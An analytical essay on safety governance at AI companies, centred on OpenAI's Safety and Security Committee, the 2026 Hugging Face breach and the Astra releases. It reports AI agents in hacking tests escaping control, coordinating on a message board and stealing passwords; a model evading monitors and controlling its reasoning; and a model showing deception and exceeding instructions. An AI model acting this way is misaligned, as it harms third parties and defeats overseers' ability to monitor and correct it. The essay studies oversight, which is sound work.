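In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. One of them, Jan Leike, said the company was letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). He soon joined Anthropic, and OpenAI closed the team.

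On 28 May 2024 OpenAI's board set up the first Safety and Security Committee (SSC), led by four directors including Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety practices, which meant Altman was helping to assess his own management. It could only make recommendations to the full board. Later that year OpenAI made the committee independent and removed Altman from it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

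Superalignment was a research team with no authority to halt work, so its leaders could do little except argue or resign. The board created the committee within two weeks after they left, which suggests that public embarrassment influenced the decision more than anything the team had achieved internally.

### The committee's record

The best evidence of what the committee has done since then is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had held up models on many other occasions by requesting more data before a final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of two advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript and calls the testimony encouraging.

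In these cases, the safety function itself seems to have produced the result. The two delays are some evidence, but how strong it is depends on how many models the committee had reviewed and whether either delay made OpenAI give up something it wanted. Kolter's published answers cover neither point. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee or that the delays were short and convenient.

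Not For Private Gain mainly criticizes the committee for being made up of part-time directors, with no public evidence that any staff are dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The OpenAI Foundation has hired people to give away money, but by September 2026 it still had no chief executive. When asked about safety research at the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer is weaker evidence because the question was only about research, but the description is still odd, since the Foundation's committee can halt the company's releases.

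The committee became more expert in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped to develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be the second Foundation-only director that OpenAI had promised the attorneys general by late October. Christiano can question a test result in detail, as few company directors could, but he still depends on others to bring him the results.

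### The Hugging Face breach as a chain of decisions

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which together show what its staff knew and decided at each stage.

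| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One internal team saw an agent (a model working by itself) using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know what this meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
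| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and fixed the faults they had found |
| 7 July | The repaired service was running | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
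| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | Responders began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Stolen passwords matched those in Hugging Face's own investigation | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |
| 25 July | The investigation had identified the model mainly responsible | OpenAI stopped all training and use of it |

The decision on 27 June is the most revealing, because stopping the test would have caused little disruption. The people on call had already worked out that agents were using the message board and moving through the network, but they judged that the run could continue. No customer was waiting for the test and no launch date depended on that run, so commercial pressure is not an obvious explanation. The staff may have got used to agents misbehaving in tests, a version of the normalisation of deviance at NASA. An OpenAI employee quoted by Not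 For Private Gain said that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

In fairness to the on-call staff, a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, and an alert looks much more important after a break-in than it did at the time. It is also unclear how many similar alerts they had correctly ignored that month.

The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that somebody had taken control of one of its internal services during the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. Similarly, the managers who approved Challenger's launch lacked crucial information that people below them had. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. It has since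 promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and approve restarting it, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures or whether the committee had any part in these decisions. The SSC can halt a release, but it had no obvious way to learn that it should halt a test. It probably did not get a useful warning, since even the leaders of the response had not put the evidence together. OpenAI describes the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that advises management on risk, as reviewing the investigation and the repairs afterwards.

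OpenAI and its critics disagree mainly about how to judge the facts. The company calls the breach a "warning shot" and accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, but it also describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and previously unknown software flaws. Not For Private Gain considers the breach foreseeable and avoidable. The critics are right about the restart, because OpenAI had just seen the same kind of models take over a service. That was enough warning, even though OpenAI could not have predicted which flaws the models would use next.

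Nobody outside OpenAI has published an independent account of these decisions. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period leaves out the warnings in May, the advice on 27 June and the response on 5 July. The investigators studied how the agents behaved, and the public has to rely on OpenAI for information about the staff's decisions. This may change, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve documents (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

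OpenAI also decided which work to monitor. Before July, it was already using software to read models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests, where the models had the fewest safeguards. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored passwords and keys from OpenAI's own systems. If the rule had applied and someone had answered the page at once, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents were reading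 those passwords and keys.

The new rule would have worked only if responders had known which tests to pause, and on 19 July they had to find that out first. OpenAI is building a tool that can halt a category of tests at once. The definition of a false alert also matters, because on 27 June staff could have argued that the alert was false since the activity came from an authorised test. A better rule would require a pause unless someone can show that the activity stayed within the test's limits.

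OpenAI's security staff and a monitoring tool eventually stopped the tests, and Hugging Face's announcement helped the staff understand what had happened. Neither the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) nor the Safety Advisory Group is known to have played a role before 20 July.

### The August pause and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next decision followed a written rule in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the framework's "critical" level of hacking ability. The framework therefore required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch had needed a rule like this one, which applied without anyone having to prove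 that Astra was dangerous.

OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, moved staff to security and safety, and held back its largest training run until 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if models' abilities outpaced its safety work. The article quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, who thought more researchers would have left without a pause.

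The framework seems to have caused the slowdown of Astra. The wider pause in training looks more like a decision by senior executives under pressure from the breach, state officials and perhaps their own staff. The new precautions also created a lasting need for extra computing for monitoring, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20 per cent.

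The team most closely associated with the framework may no longer have existed by then. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in other teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denies disbanding the team but does not dispute that its work was divided. The company says the leaders of each area report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

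Spreading specialists among the teams that build models has advantages, as NASA found, provided that somebody outside those teams pays and promotes them. Having them report to Jain would help with that. But The Next Web also reports that OpenAI moved its safety work back into research in July, so Jain may ultimately report to people responsible for building models. Specialists in separate teams also find it harder to see a danger that combines several of their subjects.

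Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, had announced his departure days before the breach. The head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety also left. Twelve executives, including several on the commercial side, left OpenAI in the first eight months of the year, so this was not obviously a revolt by safety staff. Jain was in the post by mid-August, so there was no long vacancy like the one at Silicon Valley Bank.

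On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing the slowdown.

The SSC had the power to halt the release, so it must at least have let it go ahead. OpenAI did not mention the committee in either of the safety statements it published that week, so outsiders cannot tell what the directors asked or whether they demanded changes. The directors had at least two difficult matters to consider.

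The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow down at the critical level but did not specify which safeguards would be enough to continue. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised its safeguards at the moment it needed them. This is a weakness because a company that writes the conditions for resuming after it has stopped will be tempted to choose ones it can meet quickly.

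**Weaker monitoring.** OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model was better at controlling its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had reported that such monitoring could have caught the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's answer to the second point, that Astra seemed to need less watching, was reasonable. In a test based on the breach, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. However, Britain's AI Security Institute published simulations on 28 September in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, and the two tests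 measured different things. The directors might still have asked harder questions if they had seen both results before the release.

That month OpenAI also began requiring Astra and similar models to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model does what people intend, before its own staff may use them. This gives the company a formal point at which to stop a model before it does any work on important internal systems.

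Not For Private Gain points out that these internal protections have weaker legal backing. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. The state can penalise OpenAI for breaking it, but the document mostly covers released models. The Preparedness Framework also covers models inside the company, where the Hugging Face breach began.

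### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Jain said tests had found high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

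A model that exceeds its instructions may be easy to catch if it reports its actions honestly, but one that also deceives its users is much harder to correct. OpenAI has abandoned only one version of GPT-6, and it intends to build later versions on the same underlying model and work on these faults.

Press reports quote Jain explaining the decision, which was clearly based on her team's tests, but do not establish who made it. The SSC may have demanded the cancellation, or managers may have withdrawn the model before the committee had to act. If managers acted first, the safety function worked by influencing them, and the committee's formal record would not include its most important success of the year.

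OpenAI was also under outside pressure. It cancelled the release on the day Britain's institute published its findings on the earlier Astra, a few days after news that OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian government medical data. Even so, this is the best example so far of a safety function at an AI company changing an expensive decision. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have tested GPT-6.1 Astra and objected to it, and the company could have released it with a warning, as it had with its predecessor.

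According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, scrapping Astra 6.1 lost OpenAI a major launch the day before its DevDay event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson considers the theory that the company was only seeking publicity, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. No public figure exists for the lost revenue.

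### Anthropic

In August 2026, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, although in those cases people had given them internet access by mistake.

Anthropic has since delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Unlike a delayed release, this also postpones any danger inside the company. The law that chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed would require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, but only before a finished model is used.

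It is unclear who deserves credit for the delay. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve such plans jointly, but Amodei was also arguing publicly for slower development, so he may have wanted the delay whatever the officer thought. Without an earlier objection from the officer, the delay shows only that the company was willing to wait.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at both companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

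The report is a warning about the safety functions, because employees who trust their internal channels have less reason to take their fears to a journalist. However, it gives no number beyond "many", and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. The report also describes a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. On this evidence, ordinary employees were pressing the companies to stop, as were the officials whose job it is to do so.

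### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is much less to report about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and no published case shows a safety official at any of them stopping a model that managers wanted to release. Meta said in August 2026 that one of its models had also hacked real systems during testing, but the public evidence does not show who at Meta saw warnings or who had the authority to stop the test. At xAI, the clearest case is still the release of Grok 4 without a model card.

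An assessor should not treat a company as safer just because fewer of its failures are public. Its safety staff could be resolving problems early, or they could rarely object. OpenAI's record looks worse than other companies' partly because a court made its directors testify and a victim announced the break-in.

### Should a company make this decision by itself?

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. He points partly to OpenAI's record. Its agents had repeatedly escaped its control, and after they accessed the Australian medical data, it apparently did not tell officials for weeks. He also argues that even a company with a perfect record has a financial reason to decide that its own model is safe enough, because the company with the best model gains customers. If one developer holds back, its rivals may take advantage. Jackson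 therefore wants governments to assess new models and decide whether companies may release them.

AI companies have sometimes delayed or stopped development. OpenAI's committee delayed two models, and the company also slowed Astra, paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed a training run. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who has often criticised the company, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to.

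This record shows that AI companies will sometimes give up a launch for safety, but it is much weaker evidence that they will stop whenever they should. Nearly all the well-documented stops came after the Hugging Face breach, when regulators, customers and employees were paying close attention, and most lasted a few weeks. Nobody yet knows what a company will do when the public has lost interest and a rival is about to release something better. As Jackson's argument would predict, OpenAI's pause did not persuade Anthropic to stop in August.

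A government decision would not necessarily have been stricter. American officials examined GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said they had asked for no changes. The Next Web (2026) points out that this was weak reassurance, because the review was voluntary and the release did not need the officials' approval. Even with the power to refuse approval, the same officials might have let the model through. The European Commission can evaluate a model and restrict it, but it does not approve models in advance either.

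Jackson has the stronger argument about who should have the final say. A company that profits from a release should not be the only judge of whether it is safe, for the same reason that bank staff who make loans should not set their own lending limits. But a regulator would still need internal safety staff under his proposal. OpenAI's own tests found the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra. A regulator deciding on that model would have needed Jain's results and some assurance that nobody had softened them before they reached the regulator.
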